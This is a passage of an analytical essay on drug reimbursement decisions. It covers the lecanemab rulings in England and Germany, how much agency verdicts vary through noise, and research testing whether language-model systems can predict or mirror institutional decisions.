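NICE's *Advice on lecanemab for treating mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia* (2026) records that a panel upheld two of Eisai's seven appeal points. The first was that Eisai had received NHS England's explanation of the infusion cost only four working days before the committee's third meeting. NICE argued that the document only explained an existing estimate. But the committee had been undecided before receiving it and adopted the estimate afterwards, so the panel ruled that Eisai should have had more time to respond.

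Second, the panel found it unreasonable to measure the disease's effect on carers with the EQ-5D, the general questionnaire that NICE prefers. Eisai said that 38% of carers in the study NICE used had reported perfect health, whatever the stage of the patient's disease. The committee had tried to compensate by counting 1.8 carers for each patient, but the panel did not think this was enough, because research, experts and carers all indicated that the questionnaire missed much of the burden.

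Eisai complained that NICE was inconsistent because it had assumed that the effect of donanemab, a similar drug, would last longer than its own drug's. The panel rejected the complaint. It accepted that the two drugs had different trials and that their patients stopped treatment for different reasons, so the cases were not comparable.

It is unclear whether a fairer procedure would have changed the verdict. NICE staff told the panel that neither infusion cost would have produced an acceptable cost-effectiveness ratio. But the committee had said in its 2025 guidance that the choice between them could affect whether the drug was cost-effective.

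### Germany's finding of no added benefit

In February 2026 Germany's G-BA found no proven added benefit for lecanemab over standard care, according to Alzheimer Europe's *Gemeinsame Bundesausschuss finds no added benefit for lecanemab in Germany* (2026). IQWiG had reached the same conclusion. According to heise online's *Lecanemab*, IQWiG analysed people with mild cognitive impairment and people with mild dementia separately, rather than relying on the result for the whole trial, and found no statistically significant advantage in either group. For people with mild dementia who would take lecanemab alone, IQWiG's *Lecanemab (early Alzheimer's disease)* (2026) lists no relevant study.

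Dividing a trial into smaller groups makes an effect harder to prove. One results table from the G-BA (2026) covers 497 people, just over a quarter of the full trial. If the effect and the variation between patients were the same in this group as in the full trial, the test statistic would fall from about 4.1, which is very unlikely to occur by chance, to about 2.1, only slightly above the usual cut-off of 1.96. The German analysis also counted how many patients worsened by a set amount, which usually makes a small average difference harder to detect.

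Dividing the trial makes sense because the G-BA compares a new drug with the right standard treatment for each group of patients. The G-BA (2026) chose best supportive care for people with mild cognitive impairment, while people with mild dementia in England can already take other drugs. Averaging over both groups could make a drug that helps only one of them appear to help both. But requiring proof in each group increases the risk of missing a real benefit in both. NICE was more willing to take the first risk, at least on the clinical question, while Germany was more willing to take the second. Inductive risk can therefore explain much of their disagreement about whether the drug has a proven benefit.

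### The position in late 2026

The verdicts have had different effects. Lecanemab has been available in Germany since September 2025, and the G-BA's finding led to price negotiations but added no limits on prescribing.

In England, the appeal sent the case back to the committee. A manufacturer expected the committee to apply the higher threshold, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE opens consultation on previously-rejected Alzheimer's treatments donanemab and lecanemab* (2026). The higher threshold alone would not be enough, since £93,769 is nearly four times £25,000. The committee met for the fourth time on 8 July 2026. By the end of July, Eisai had accepted the committee's assumptions as the basis for price talks, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Pharmaceutical companies in talks with NICE about access to Alzheimer's drugs* (2026). In early November, the health service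 still did not routinely fund lecanemab, and former prime minister David Cameron joined specialists and former ministers in calling for a dedicated dementia drug fund, according to BriefTea's *David Cameron Demands NHS Ends Dementia Drug Block*.

Denmark refused the similar drug donanemab on 25 November 2026. The Danish Medicines Council was unsure how much the drug delays the disease and was concerned about serious side effects, according to B.T.'s *Medicinrådet anbefaler ikke Eli Lilly-medicin mod Alzheimers* (2026). The US drug regulator, which licenses drugs but does not decide whether to pay for them, has approved a form of lecanemab that patients can inject at home from the start of treatment (Pinching, *FDA approves Leqembi Iqlik subcutaneous initiation dose for Alzheimer's disease*, 2026).

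### Which disputes are about values

The disputes over lecanemab fall into different classes, although some belong to more than one.

| Point of dispute | Positions | Main type |
|---|---|---|
| How long the effect lasts after treatment | Eisai tied it to amyloid, while NICE's reviewers assumed it would be gone about five years after stopping | Fact, still unknown |
| Cost of an infusion | Eisai estimated £139 and NHS England £432 | Fact |
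| Effect on carers' health | NICE used the EQ-5D, which the appeal panel found inadequate | Fact |
| Carers' lost earnings | NICE's rules exclude them | Declared value |
| Whether a difference of about half a point matters | Specialists and patients said yes, and the Faculty of Public Health doubted it | Value |
| Whether each patient group needs separate proof | Germany required it, while NICE used the whole licensed population | Evidence standard, which contains a value |
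| Time to respond to the cost document | Eisai had four working days | Procedure |
| Effect of a negative verdict | Germany negotiates the price, while England withholds routine funding | Procedure |

New evidence could settle some of the factual disputes. If the UK approved home injections, the cost of infusions would matter much less. How long the drug's effect lasts will be harder to settle. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Wirkung und Sicherheit von Lecanemab können über fünf Jahre erhalten bleiben* (2026) reports that it may last for five years. But people on placebo could switch to lecanemab after 18 months, so the later data have no randomised comparison with untreated patients.

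Better data would not settle how much a delay of four to six months is worth. The cut-offs that the Faculty of Public Health cited came from the research literature, not from a body entitled to set values for the health service. NICE avoids setting a cut-off by converting the delay into QALYs and comparing the gain with the cost. This makes explicit how much NICE values the delay, but that valuation can only be as good as the questionnaires used to calculate the QALYs. The appeal panel found that one of these questionnaires did not work for carers.

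## How much do verdicts vary when the values stay nearly the same?

England and Germany judged lecanemab under different laws and answered different questions, so comparing them can't show how much of their disagreement was noise. Bodies that share rules or serve much the same public make a better test. NICE has several committees that all work from one manual. Germany's IQWiG and G-BA rate the same drugs under the same procedure. Canada's Drug Agency and its Quebec counterpart, INESSS, often review the same drug at about the same time. These bodies may still differ in their values, but should do so less than countries do.

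### NICE's four committees

NICE has four standing committees, A to D, whose members serve three-year terms. *The Alphabet Lottery*, by Macaulay, Liu and colleagues, compared the committees' verdicts in 298 appraisals from October 2009 to November 2018. It separated full recommendations from "optimised" ones, which fund a drug for only some groups of patients.

| Committee | Appraisals | Fully recommended | Optimised | Either |
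|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 79 | 68% | 16% | 85% |
| **B** | 62 | 65% | 21% | 85% |
| **C** | 91 | 53% | 33% | 86% |
| **D** | 66 | 39% | 36% | 76% |

Committee D gave far fewer full recommendations than the others, and the differences between committees were statistically significant (p < 0.01). But it also gave more optimised recommendations than any other committee. When full and optimised recommendations both count as positive, the differences are no longer significant (p = 0.27). Neither way of counting is quite right, because an optimised recommendation may exclude a few patients or most of them.

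The larger problem is that NICE doesn't assign topics at random. NICE says that each committee considers its own list of technologies and that topics under way do not move between committees. Committee D may have received more drugs that suited only some patients. Macaulay and colleagues could check whether the mix of cancer and other drugs explained the committees' different rates. NICE refused 25% of cancer drugs and 9% of others, so a committee with many cancer drugs would look strict. But committee D had the lowest rate of full recommendations both for cancer (38%) and for other diseases (40%).

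An earlier version of the study gives a better reason to doubt that committee D had its own standards. *Damned If You 'D'* (Macaulay, Roibu and colleagues, 2017) covered 216 appraisals up to May 2017. By then, committee D had fully recommended 12 of 44 drugs (27%) and committee A 45 of 60 (75%). If the later sample includes all of these appraisals, subtracting them leaves 82 newer ones. In those, committee D fully recommended 14 of 22 drugs (64%), compared with 47% for A and B and 38% for C, so it went from the strictest committee to the most generous within 18 months. A change in its members or its topics would explain this better than a lasting difference in how it read the manual.

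Dakin, Devlin and colleagues (2013) compared NICE's committees in *The Influence of Cost-effectiveness and Other Factors on NICE Decisions*, the working-paper version of the regression study of NICE's decisions up to 2011. They found no statistically significant differences between committees after allowing for each drug's cost-effectiveness ratio, the type of disease and other features. These adjustments account for some of the differences in the topics each committee considered.

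That result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the committees influenced the ratios. Dakin and colleagues left out any ratio that NICE, according to its guidance, did not believe. If one committee habitually preferred pessimistic survival forecasts, the drugs it appraised would have high ratios in the data, and its refusals would look like ordinary responses to poor value for money.

The model's errors also suggest that the choice of cost-effectiveness ratio affects verdicts. Dakin and colleagues reviewed 22 refusals of drugs that the model had predicted NICE would approve. In nine of them, the committee had judged the true ratio to be substantially higher than the reported one, without giving a figure. When the team used the lowest available ratio for every approved drug and the highest for every refused one, the share of verdicts predicted correctly rose from 87% to 93%. Some improvement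 was inevitable because the team chose the ratios to fit the verdicts, but the result suggests that much of the model's error came from not using the estimate the committee believed.

Kievit, Ackermann and colleagues, in *NICE Committee Decisions and Reasoning Around Acceptable ICERs*, read 53 appraisals from the year before the threshold rose in April 2026. Committees typically said they would accept a ratio of "around £20,000" or "around £30,000" and justified this in the manual's terms. There were no clear trends across committees, so they seem to apply the threshold similarly, although two committees could still choose different ends of the range for the same drug.

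All these comparisons use approval rates, which can show that one committee is stricter than another (level noise), but not whether two equally strict committees would refuse different drugs (pattern and occasion noise). Committees A and B, for example, each gave a positive verdict to 85% of their drugs. If both had judged the same 100 drugs at that rate, each would have refused 15. They would have disagreed on none if they refused the same 15, and on 30 if their refusals did not overlap.

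*Review of Possible Causes of Variation* (Ling, Nuabor and colleagues, 2018) found that NICE's rate of full recommendations ranged from 44% to 67%, depending on which of ten academic groups had reviewed the companies' evidence. Three of the groups had reviewed fewer than 20 drugs each, so chance alone could produce a good part of that spread.

### Two German bodies and the same dossiers

In Germany, unlike at NICE, two bodies publish verdicts on the same drug. IQWiG recommends a rating, and the G-BA sets the final one about three months later, after a hearing.

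Peinemann and Labeit (2019), in *Varying results of early benefit assessment of newly approved pharmaceutical drugs*, matched 457 research questions that both IQWiG and the G-BA had answered between 2011 and 2017. IQWiG found an added benefit in 101 (22%) and the G-BA in 139 (30%), a statistically significant difference (p = 0.004). Peinemann and Labeit suggest that the results differed because IQWiG used its own thresholds to grade added benefit, while the G-BA held public hearings and was more flexible in applying criteria and interpreting results.

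Judging by the totals alone, the two bodies could have disagreed on anywhere from 38 questions (8%) to 240 (53%), the latter if they never found a benefit on the same question. *Increasing Divergence of IQWiG & G-BA Benefit Assessments Over Time?*, by Macaulay and Mohamoud, compares their verdicts case by case in 261 assessments up to September 2018. The G-BA found a benefit that IQWiG had not in 34, and the reverse happened in eight, so they disagreed in 16% of assessments about whether there was any benefit. In another 14%, both found a benefit but graded it differently.

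The G-BA was more generous in 34 of the 42 disagreements and stricter in the other eight. It would take at least 26 disagreements (34 minus eight) to produce the gap between the two bodies' approval rates. The remaining 16, which make up 6% of the assessments, cancel out in the totals because eight went in each direction. A difference in strictness alone can't explain these 16, since it would have made all the disagreements go the same way.

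Noise is not the only other explanation, as the early cases show. Ruof, Schwartz and colleagues (2013), in *Early benefit assessment (EBA) in Germany*, went through the first 27 assessments and described why the two bodies had parted:

- **New data.** IQWiG found no added benefit for a combination of three HIV drugs. The company then submitted more clinical data during the hearing process, and the G-BA found a minor benefit. The two bodies had judged different evidence.
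- **A different standard of proof.** IQWiG rejected the comparison in the trials of belimumab, a drug for lupus, because the trials had not adapted patients' steroid doses. The G-BA accepted the same trials and found a considerable benefit.
- **A different view of harm.** IQWiG found no added benefit from eribulin, a breast cancer drug, in either of two groups of patients. The G-BA weighed the side effects differently. It found a minor benefit for patients who could not have certain standard chemotherapies again, and less benefit than existing treatment for those who could.

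New data should matter less when the G-BA asks IQWiG for an addendum, a short supplementary report that usually analyses material the company has added, because both bodies then have the same evidence. Dintsios, Worm and colleagues (2019), in *Different interpretation of additional evidence for HTA by the commissioned HTA body*, studied 90 such addenda, which covered 124 groups of patients. In a two-way classification, the G-BA agreed with the addendum on 76 groups, was more favourable on 29 and was less favourable on 19. They disagreed on 39% of the groups, and kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.18.

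The two agencies still disagreed when they shared the evidence. The G-BA was more generous than IQWiG in 29 of the 48 departures and stricter in 19, so a difference in strictness accounts for only ten of them. The 39% comes from contested dossiers, where the G-BA had asked for an addendum. Where it had not, the overall distribution of its ratings did not differ significantly from IQWiG's, so applying the 39% to all German assessments would exaggerate the noise.

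Some of those departures also followed a pattern. Dintsios and colleagues found that they were associated with effects on mortality, unmet need, the positions of doctors' organisations and the yearly cost of the existing treatment. An agency could declare a preference for drugs that meet an unmet need as one of its values. The influence of the existing treatment's cost is harder to defend, since the rating is supposed to measure benefit, but a consistent response to cost would still be bias, not noise.

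The German figures may also be too low, because the G-BA reads IQWiG's report before it decides and may adopt a conclusion it would not have reached alone. Two bodies working separately would probably disagree more often.

### Canada and Quebec

Canada's two agencies are closer to working separately. Lejeune, Cooper and Savoie compared 48 recommendations issued between 2020 and 2023 on drugs for rare diseases other than cancer (*Reference Framework, Key Decision-Making Factors, and the Impact of Critical Parameters*). Canada's Drug Agency was positive about 42 (88%) and INESSS about 27 (56%). The two agencies reached different conclusions on 19 (40%).

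These figures are enough to reconstruct the individual splits, if every verdict counts as either yes or no. Let *a* be the number of drugs that only Canada's Drug Agency supported and *b* the number that only INESSS supported:

a + b = 19

a − b = 42 − 27 = 15

So *a* is 17 and *b* is 2, which fixes the rest of the table:

| | INESSS positive | INESSS negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Canada's Drug Agency positive** | 25 | 17 | 42 |
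| **Canada's Drug Agency negative** | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| **Total** | 27 | 21 | 48 |

The agencies agreed on 29 of the 48 drugs, or 60%. With these approval rates, they would agree on 55% by chance, so kappa is (0.604 − 0.547) ÷ (1 − 0.547) ≈ 0.13.

Most of the disagreement behind that low kappa comes from a difference in strictness, and the agencies have more in common than it suggests. INESSS supported 15 fewer drugs than Canada's Drug Agency, so at least 15 of the 19 splits were unavoidable. Even if INESSS had supported only drugs that Canada's Drug Agency also supported, kappa would have been just 0.31. The other four splits, two in each direction, are 8% of the sample.

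The agencies may still rank drugs in different orders. Canada's Drug Agency refused only six drugs, and INESSS refused four of those. INESSS refused 44% of all the drugs, so it would have refused two or three of the six even if the two agencies' verdicts were unrelated. The difference is too small to show much about whether their rankings agree.

The difference in strictness is probably not noise, because it is so one-sided. Lejeune and colleagues found that the agencies gave similar reasons for their refusals but weighted them differently, and that Canada's Drug Agency refused none of the drugs because of cost or toxicity. That agency can support an expensive drug on condition that the price falls, so part of the gap may be procedural. If no published rule requires INESSS to be stricter about rare diseases, the rest of the gap would count as consistent but undeclared.

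The agencies agree much more often about cancer drugs. Groff and Raad matched 57 submissions from 2024 and 2025 in *Quantifying CDA-INESSS Differences in Oncology HTA*. Canada's Drug Agency refused two and INESSS refused eight. The agencies therefore disagreed on between six submissions, if INESSS refused both that Canada's Drug Agency refused, and ten, if it refused neither. That is between 11% and 18%, less than half the rate for rare diseases.

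But two agencies can both give a drug a positive verdict and still have very different opinions of its value. Both agencies recommended a specific price cut for 29 of the cancer drugs. For a quarter of these drugs, INESSS recommended a cut at least 25 percentage points larger than Canada's Drug Agency did, and for another quarter, a cut at least five points smaller. At the extremes, INESSS's recommended cut was 62 points larger for one drug and 77 points smaller for another.

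Groff and Raad think these gaps probably come from the agencies' changes to the companies' economic models, such as different survival forecasts or a narrower group of patients. They warn that the cuts are not strictly comparable because the agencies may have started from different versions of a model. Still, the differences are large in both directions, so it doesn't look like one agency is consistently tougher on price.

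### Panels that judged the same cases

No two of these bodies are true duplicates, so the best evidence on how much duplicates would disagree comes from medicine, where researchers have convened separate expert panels to judge the same cases.

Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, set up three panels on coronary revascularisation, which restores blood flow to the heart, and three on hysterectomy, the removal of the womb. Each panel had nine members from several disciplines. The researchers drew them by stratified random sampling from a list of experts nominated by medical societies, so the panels all had the same mandate and constituency.

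The panels used a method that RAND, a US research organisation, developed with the University of California, Los Angeles. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) describes how it works. Panellists receive a review of the evidence and a long list of clinical scenarios, each specifying a patient's symptoms, history and test results. They rate every scenario from 1 (the harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms), first alone at home and then again after meeting to discuss their differences, with no pressure to agree. The method normally classes a procedure as inappropriate for that kind of patient if the median rating is 1 to 3.

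| Judgement | Disagreement between pairs of panels | Three-way kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Is coronary revascularisation inappropriate? | 4% to 6% | 0.52 |
| Is coronary revascularisation necessary? | 7% to 8% | 0.83 |
| Is hysterectomy inappropriate? | 12% to 30% | 0.51 |

The first and last rows have nearly the same kappa, although the hysterectomy panels disagreed several times as often as the heart panels. The heart panels must have put almost every scenario in one category, which lowers kappa just as a high approval rate does for agencies.

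Small disagreements about scenarios can have large effects on patients. When Shekelle and colleagues applied each panel's ratings to people who had undergone the procedures, the share of cases classed as inappropriate varied by 100% depending on the panel, and the share classed as necessary varied by 20%. They concluded that nobody should use the ratings alone to direct an individual patient's care.

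A second experiment shows that verdicts also depend on who sits on the panel and how it works. *Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels* (1999) compared three panels' scores for 2,894 scenarios and found a weighted kappa of 0.53. One panel was all ophthalmologists. The other two were made up of doctors from several specialties, one meeting in person and the other taking part by mail. Researchers then matched 1,020 real operations to the scenarios. According to the first two panels' ratings, 92% of the operations were appropriate, compared with only 70% according to the mail panel's.

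The panel of ophthalmologists and the panel of doctors who met in person seem to agree well, partly because few patients in the study had questionable operations. The ophthalmologists considered surgery inappropriate in 0.4% of all the scenarios, while the other two panels did so in about 7%. Some of this gap is presumably a stable difference between specialties, but an agency that wants one standard would still regard it as noise if the verdict depended on which specialists happened to be on the committee.

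These experiments come closest to measuring noise directly, but the panels' task differed from a funding decision. It was easier in some ways because the panels ignored cost, so they didn't have to extend survival forecasts or estimate a cost-effectiveness ratio. But they also had to rate hundreds or thousands of short scenarios, which was harder than the work of a reimbursement committee that can spend several meetings on one drug and has written rules to guide it.

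### Rival models of the same drug

The panels all started from the same summary of the evidence. A reimbursement committee depends on an economic model, and two teams can build very different models from the same trials.

NICE's early appraisals provide a test, because the company and an independent academic group usually submitted models at the same time, often using the same studies. *Exploration of the difference in results of economic submissions* (Chauhan, Miners and Fischer, 2007) compares the two models in the 32 of the first 82 appraisals where this was possible. The companies estimated a larger health gain than the academics in 21 of 29 cases, and a higher extra cost in eight of 32. In the 29 cases with both measures, the company's model was more favourable to the drug on both in 15 and less favourable on both in two.

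Most of this is bias, since companies benefit from a low ratio and the differences usually went in their favour. It can't be used to estimate noise, which would require several teams with no stake in the result. But Chauhan and colleagues also tried to find out which inputs had caused the differences, and gave up on everything except the models' time horizons because the models' structures varied too much and the reports were not always clear. If specialists can't trace why two models of one drug differ, a committee will find it hard to choose between them consistently.

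Even a value with an exact formula depends on these choices. *Frequency and Acceptability of Severity Modifier in NICE Technology Appraisals* examines 41 appraisals in which the company claimed a severity weight. The company, NICE's external reviewers and the committee were all applying the same published rule, but the reviewers disagreed with the company at least partly in 15 appraisals, and in eight they thought that no weight should apply. The reasons included different modelling assumptions and views of how the disease progresses without the drug. In these disputes, the committee sided with the reviewers in seven cases and with the company in three.

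### A range for the noise

The repeated panels disagreed on between 4% and 30% of scenarios. For ordinary drug assessments, the German figure of 16% is probably the most useful single number. New data and the G-BA's greater generosity inflate it as a measure of noise, while the G-BA's access to IQWiG's report lowers it. The Canadian figure for cancer drugs, 11% to 18%, is similar. The 39% and 40% figures come from contested dossiers and from two agencies that differ greatly in strictness, so they are poor guides to noise in general.

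A reasonable estimate is that two bodies with the same values would disagree on 10% to 20% of drugs. The formula 2p(1 − p) implies that each would depart from its own settled view on about 5% to 11% of them. This estimate is a judgement based on imperfect comparisons, and the true rate of disagreement could be as low as 5% or as high as 30%, particularly for difficult drugs.

We can use the range to estimate how much noise contributes when agencies in different countries disagree on 40% of drugs, the low end of the usual figures. As before, we assume that there are two possible verdicts and that the agencies err independently.

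| Disagreement that noise alone would produce | Drugs on which settled views differ | Share of observed disagreements due to noise alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39% | 8% |
| 10% | 38% | 16% |
| 20% | 33% | 33% |
| 30% | 25% | 56% |

Within the working range, noise accounts for between a sixth and a third of the disagreements, and settled differences account for the rest. Noise would explain most of the disagreements only at the top of the wider range.

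Blind duplicate appraisals would give a cleaner estimate. NICE already has the parallel committees to do them, but it doesn't appraise many drugs. If it duplicated one appraisal in ten, as NeurIPS did with its papers, it would produce about eight pairs a year at its current rate, or roughly 80 in ten years. If the committees disagreed on 12 of those, the estimated disagreement rate would be 15%, with a 95% margin of error of about eight percentage points.

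## Can an AI system learn to decide as a particular institution does?

If an agency departs from its own settled view on about 5% to 11% of drugs, even an AI system that had learned that view perfectly would predict only about 89% to 95% of its decisions. But if the agency approves nine drugs in ten, a system could also score in that range by always predicting approval.

### A simulated Canadian committee

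Monte Carlo Committee Simulation is a system that predicts the recommendations of Canada's Drug Agency. It has 14 panellists, each a language model instructed to play a particular persona. The panellists deliberate on a company's submission and vote. The system weights the votes to produce a prediction and a measure of how certain it is.

The developers tested the system on 67 submissions, using recommendations that the agency published between October 2024 and December 2025. The language models' training data ended before then, so they could not have memorised the verdicts. The system had to predict whether the agency would refuse each drug or recommend it with conditions. Conditional recommendations are by far more common. In *Darolutamide (Nubeqa)* (2025), for instance, Canada's Drug Agency conditionally recommended a drug for advanced prostate cancer.

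The system made confident predictions for 44 submissions, and 41 were correct (93.2%). Always guessing the most common verdict would have been correct 91.8% of the time, which is 1.4 percentage points lower, a difference of less than one submission in 44.

The two percentages also seem to cover different submissions. A score of 91.8% matches 45 out of 49, and those 49 would be the 44 confident cases plus five on which the system abstained. The answer it leaned towards was right in only two of those five. Over all 49, the system was therefore right 43 times (88%), whereas always guessing "recommend with conditions" would have been right 45 times.

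These figures imply that the agency refused only four of the 49 drugs. A system that had learned the agency's values should be able to pick out those four. The developers measured how often the system ranked a randomly chosen recommended drug above a randomly chosen refused one. It did so 82% of the time, but with so few refusals the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% to 99%, which includes the 50% expected by chance.

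The uncertainty signal was more useful than the verdicts. The reported percentages imply these counts:

| Strength of the panel's vote | Submissions | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| **High** | 31 | 30 (97%) |
| **Intermediate** | 13 | 11 (85%) |
| **Weak (system abstained)** | 5 | 2 (40%) |

Five of the six errors occurred where the vote was not strong. The simulation therefore helps identify doubtful predictions, which always guessing "yes" can't do. An advisor might use such a signal to decide when to ask for human attention. The 40% figure is very imprecise, though, because it is based on only five weak cases.

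The system also predicted which of five types of condition the agency would attach, such as a price cut or a rule for stopping treatment. It got 86.3% of these individual predictions right, and all five right for 48.8% of drugs. The developers compared the 86.3% with a baseline that never predicted any condition, which was right 25.8% of the time. That baseline is too easy to beat, because predicting every condition for every drug would be right 74.2% of the time. The system's lead over the best simple baseline was therefore at most about 12 percentage points.

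The best sign of learning came from the system's predictions of which drugs would have conditions for continuing treatment. Given one drug with such a condition and one without, it ranked them in the right order 90% of the time (95% confidence interval 79% to 98%). Only 68.3% of its yes-or-no predictions were right, which suggests that it learned the relevant features but put the cut-off in the wrong place.

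A stronger test would use new drugs on which Canada's Drug Agency and Quebec's INESSS disagree. If the system could predict both decisions when simulating each agency in turn, it would have learned something specific to each, not just that Canadian agencies usually say yes.

### Who chooses the panel

The developers of a simulated committee choose its personas and the weight of each vote, so some of its values may come from the developers rather than the agency. *Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) describes two debates about which patients should receive scarce ventilators, each among six AI personas given the same facts. One panel included a Catholic bioethicist and a care theorist, and the other replaced them with a Kantian philosopher and a legal adviser. The two panels reached different outcomes. Each panel debated only once, so chance could explain the difference, but the result is a reason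 to test how much a simulated committee's decision depends on its personas.

Fourteen personas may also be less diverse than 14 people. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) cites research showing that language models vary less than the people they simulate and exaggerate majority views. On a record where more than 90% of verdicts are positive, leaning towards the majority would make a system more accurate overall but worse at spotting refusals.

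In *Developing a Proof-of-Concept Workflow Combining AI-Driven HTA Committee Simulation* (2026), Bhalla, Janoudi and Walzer used a similar method to simulate British, German and Canadian decision-makers, aiming to help companies write better questionnaires for payers. The drug was a hypothetical treatment for spinal muscular atrophy, so there were no real verdicts to compare with the simulated ones, and the work doesn't show whether the simulated committees differed as the real ones do.

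Other developers have tried to predict the questions that NICE's reviewers ask companies. In *Simulating Sponsor-HTA Conversations* (2025), a system generated 104 questions about two submissions on liver cancer, and an expert found 80% to 85% agreement with the questions NICE had asked. In *Mock EAG-Style Reviews Using Generative AI to Anticipate HTA Critique* (2026), 27 of 34 generated questions were material and answerable. These systems could be useful during assessment, but agencies with different values may ask a company the same question about a missing comparison, so predicting the question reveals little about how an agency will weigh the answer.

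### Comparing weights instead of verdicts

Weller and Barkett measure process alignment, meaning how closely an AI system weighs the factors in a case as the institution does. Their method adapts a model of human judgement that the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed in the 1950s. It has four steps:

1. Researchers describe each past case by a set of cues, such as whether a trial took too long.
2. They fit a regression that predicts the institution's decisions from the cues. The result is a list of weights showing how strongly each cue pushes the institution towards one decision or the other.
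3. They give the same cases to a language model and fit the same kind of regression to its decisions.
4. They compare the two lists of weights.

The comparison uses cosine similarity. If *w* is the institution's list of weights and *v* is the model's, then:

cos θ = (*w* · *v*) ÷ (‖*w*‖ × ‖*v*‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum, over all cues, of the product of each cue's two weights. The bottom is the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. A similarity of 1 means that the relative weights are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that they are exactly opposed.

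Here is an invented example with three cues for drug verdicts. A negative weight makes approval less likely.

| | High cost per QALY | Severe disease | Randomised trial | Similarity to agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agency** | −2 | 2 | 1 | |
| **Model A** | −4 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| **Model B** | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.33 |

Model A weights every cue twice as heavily as the agency does, so the proportions are the same and its similarity is perfect. Model B uses only whether the trial was randomised. If cost-effective drugs for severe diseases usually had randomised trials, model B might match most of the agency's verdicts, but it would misjudge a cheap, effective drug that had no randomised trial.

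Process alignment compares the weights that decision-makers give to cues, but not how strict they are overall. This matters for drug agencies because most of the disagreement between Canada's Drug Agency and INESSS over rare diseases came from a difference in strictness. A model could therefore have high process alignment with one agency while approving drugs at the other's rate.

### Human rights rulings

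Weller and Barkett first applied the method to 1,000 rulings by the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial. The court had found a violation in half of them. The language model GPT-5.4-mini coded each case for 45 yes-or-no cues, such as delay, access to a lawyer and the integrity of the tribunal. Ten language models then decided the cases.

Without guidance, the models' similarity to the court ranged from −0.21 to 0.84. Price and general benchmark scores did not predict which models would do well. GPT-5.4-mini scored highest, which might reflect its role in coding the cues, but Grok 4.1 Fast had no such role and scored almost the same.

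The researchers then told the models which cues had been strong, moderate or weak indicators in the court's past decisions. This made a large difference to some of the models that had started far from the court:

| Model | Without guidance | With the court's past policy stated |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4-mini** | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| **Minimax M2.7** | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | −0.06 | 0.63 |
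| **GPT-5.4-nano** | −0.21 | 0.70 |

The improvement was statistically significant for the last three. Mistral Large and DeepSeek-v3.2 also started close to zero, but their gains were not significant. Showing models how their weights differed from the court's and telling them to correct themselves was less reliable. It helped Claude Haiku 4.5 but cut Grok's similarity from 0.84 to about 0.50.

Models that weighed cues more like the court did also reached the court's verdict more often (r = 0.85 across all models and prompts). So for this court, how often a model reached the same verdict was a fairly good indicator of how similarly it weighed the cues.

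### Credit decisions

The second institution was a German lender. Weller and Barkett used a well-known set of 1,000 consumer credit decisions from the 1990s, with 20 cues such as loan size and the applicant's credit history. They analysed five models on 600 of the cases, half good risks and half bad.

The highest similarity without guidance was 0.06. Stating the lender's past policy raised every model's similarity, but none exceeded 0.21. Accuracy without guidance was between 44% and 54%, close to chance, while a simple regression on the same cues reached 71.5%.

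The cues predicted each model's decisions better than they predicted the lender's, so the models were following fairly stable policies of their own. Those policies differed greatly. DeepSeek-v3.2 classed 5.5% of applicants as good risks and GPT-5.4-mini classed 68%, yet their accuracy was similar, at 52.5% and 48.3%, so comparing accuracy alone would have hidden the difference.

The lender gave weight to some characteristics that discrimination law now protects, including sex and foreign-worker status. When told the lender's policy, the models gave more weight to ordinary risk factors. For example, the average weight on the applicant's checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35. But four of the five models gave less weight to foreign-worker status, and the fifth gave it the same weight as before.

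Weller and Barkett suggest that safety training may have stopped the models from copying discrimination, that the models may be unable to adopt arbitrary policies in general, or that the task may have been too hard. The first explanation fits the different treatment of protected and ordinary factors, but it can't explain why overall similarity stayed so low, since protected characteristics made up a small part of the lender's policy.

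The models' stated reasons were a poor guide to their decisions. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated foreign-worker status as highly important in 57% of cases, but that factor carried 0.15 of the weight in the model's decisions without guidance and 0.03 with it. An agency that wanted to know how an AI advisor weighs severity or uncertainty would have to test it on many cases rather than rely on the explanations in its drafts.

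### What drug verdicts would require

To apply the method to a drug agency, researchers would need enough refusals. Weller and Barkett had 500 rulings on each side. NICE refuses only about seven treatments a year, so it would take about 70 years to reach 500, and its rules have changed twice since 2022. Researchers would have to use far fewer cues or choose an outcome that contains more information than yes or no. The price cuts that the Canadian agencies recommend would be a good candidate, because they vary from drug to drug even when every verdict is positive.

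Second, the cues must describe what the committee knew before it decided. *Predictive Algorithms in HTA* (2025) trained programs to predict British and Irish verdicts from the wording of documents, and "cost effectiveness improved" was among the most important phrases. Ireland often refuses a drug unless its cost-effectiveness improves, so the phrase may have been part of the verdict rather than a reason for it. Relevant information can also be missing. Discounts are confidential, so the regression could attribute the effect of a low price to generosity towards a disease.

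The form of the regression matters too. It adds up weighted cues, whereas NICE's cost-effectiveness test multiplies and divides them. Taking logarithms solves this, because a drug then passes when:

log(extra cost) − log(extra QALYs) − log(severity weight) ≤ log(threshold)

Some rules would still need a cue of their own, such as NICE's former end-of-life rule, which applied only when two conditions held together.

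Researchers would also need to know how consistent the agency's decisions are. They could estimate its weights separately from two random halves of its verdicts and calculate how similar the two sets are. If the similarity were only 0.7, a model that scored 0.7 against one half would be about as close to the agency as the agency's record allows. They should also compare the model with other agencies, since a model that resembled NICE and Scotland's SMC equally would have learned only what the two have in common.

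Even a good estimate would describe an agency's past practice, not its declared policy, and would leave open whether an advisor should imitate that practice. Holmes notes that agencies do not apply transparent weights to additional factors, such as reducing inequalities. For those factors, there may be no official weight to give the model, only one inferred from earlier decisions.

### Following written rules

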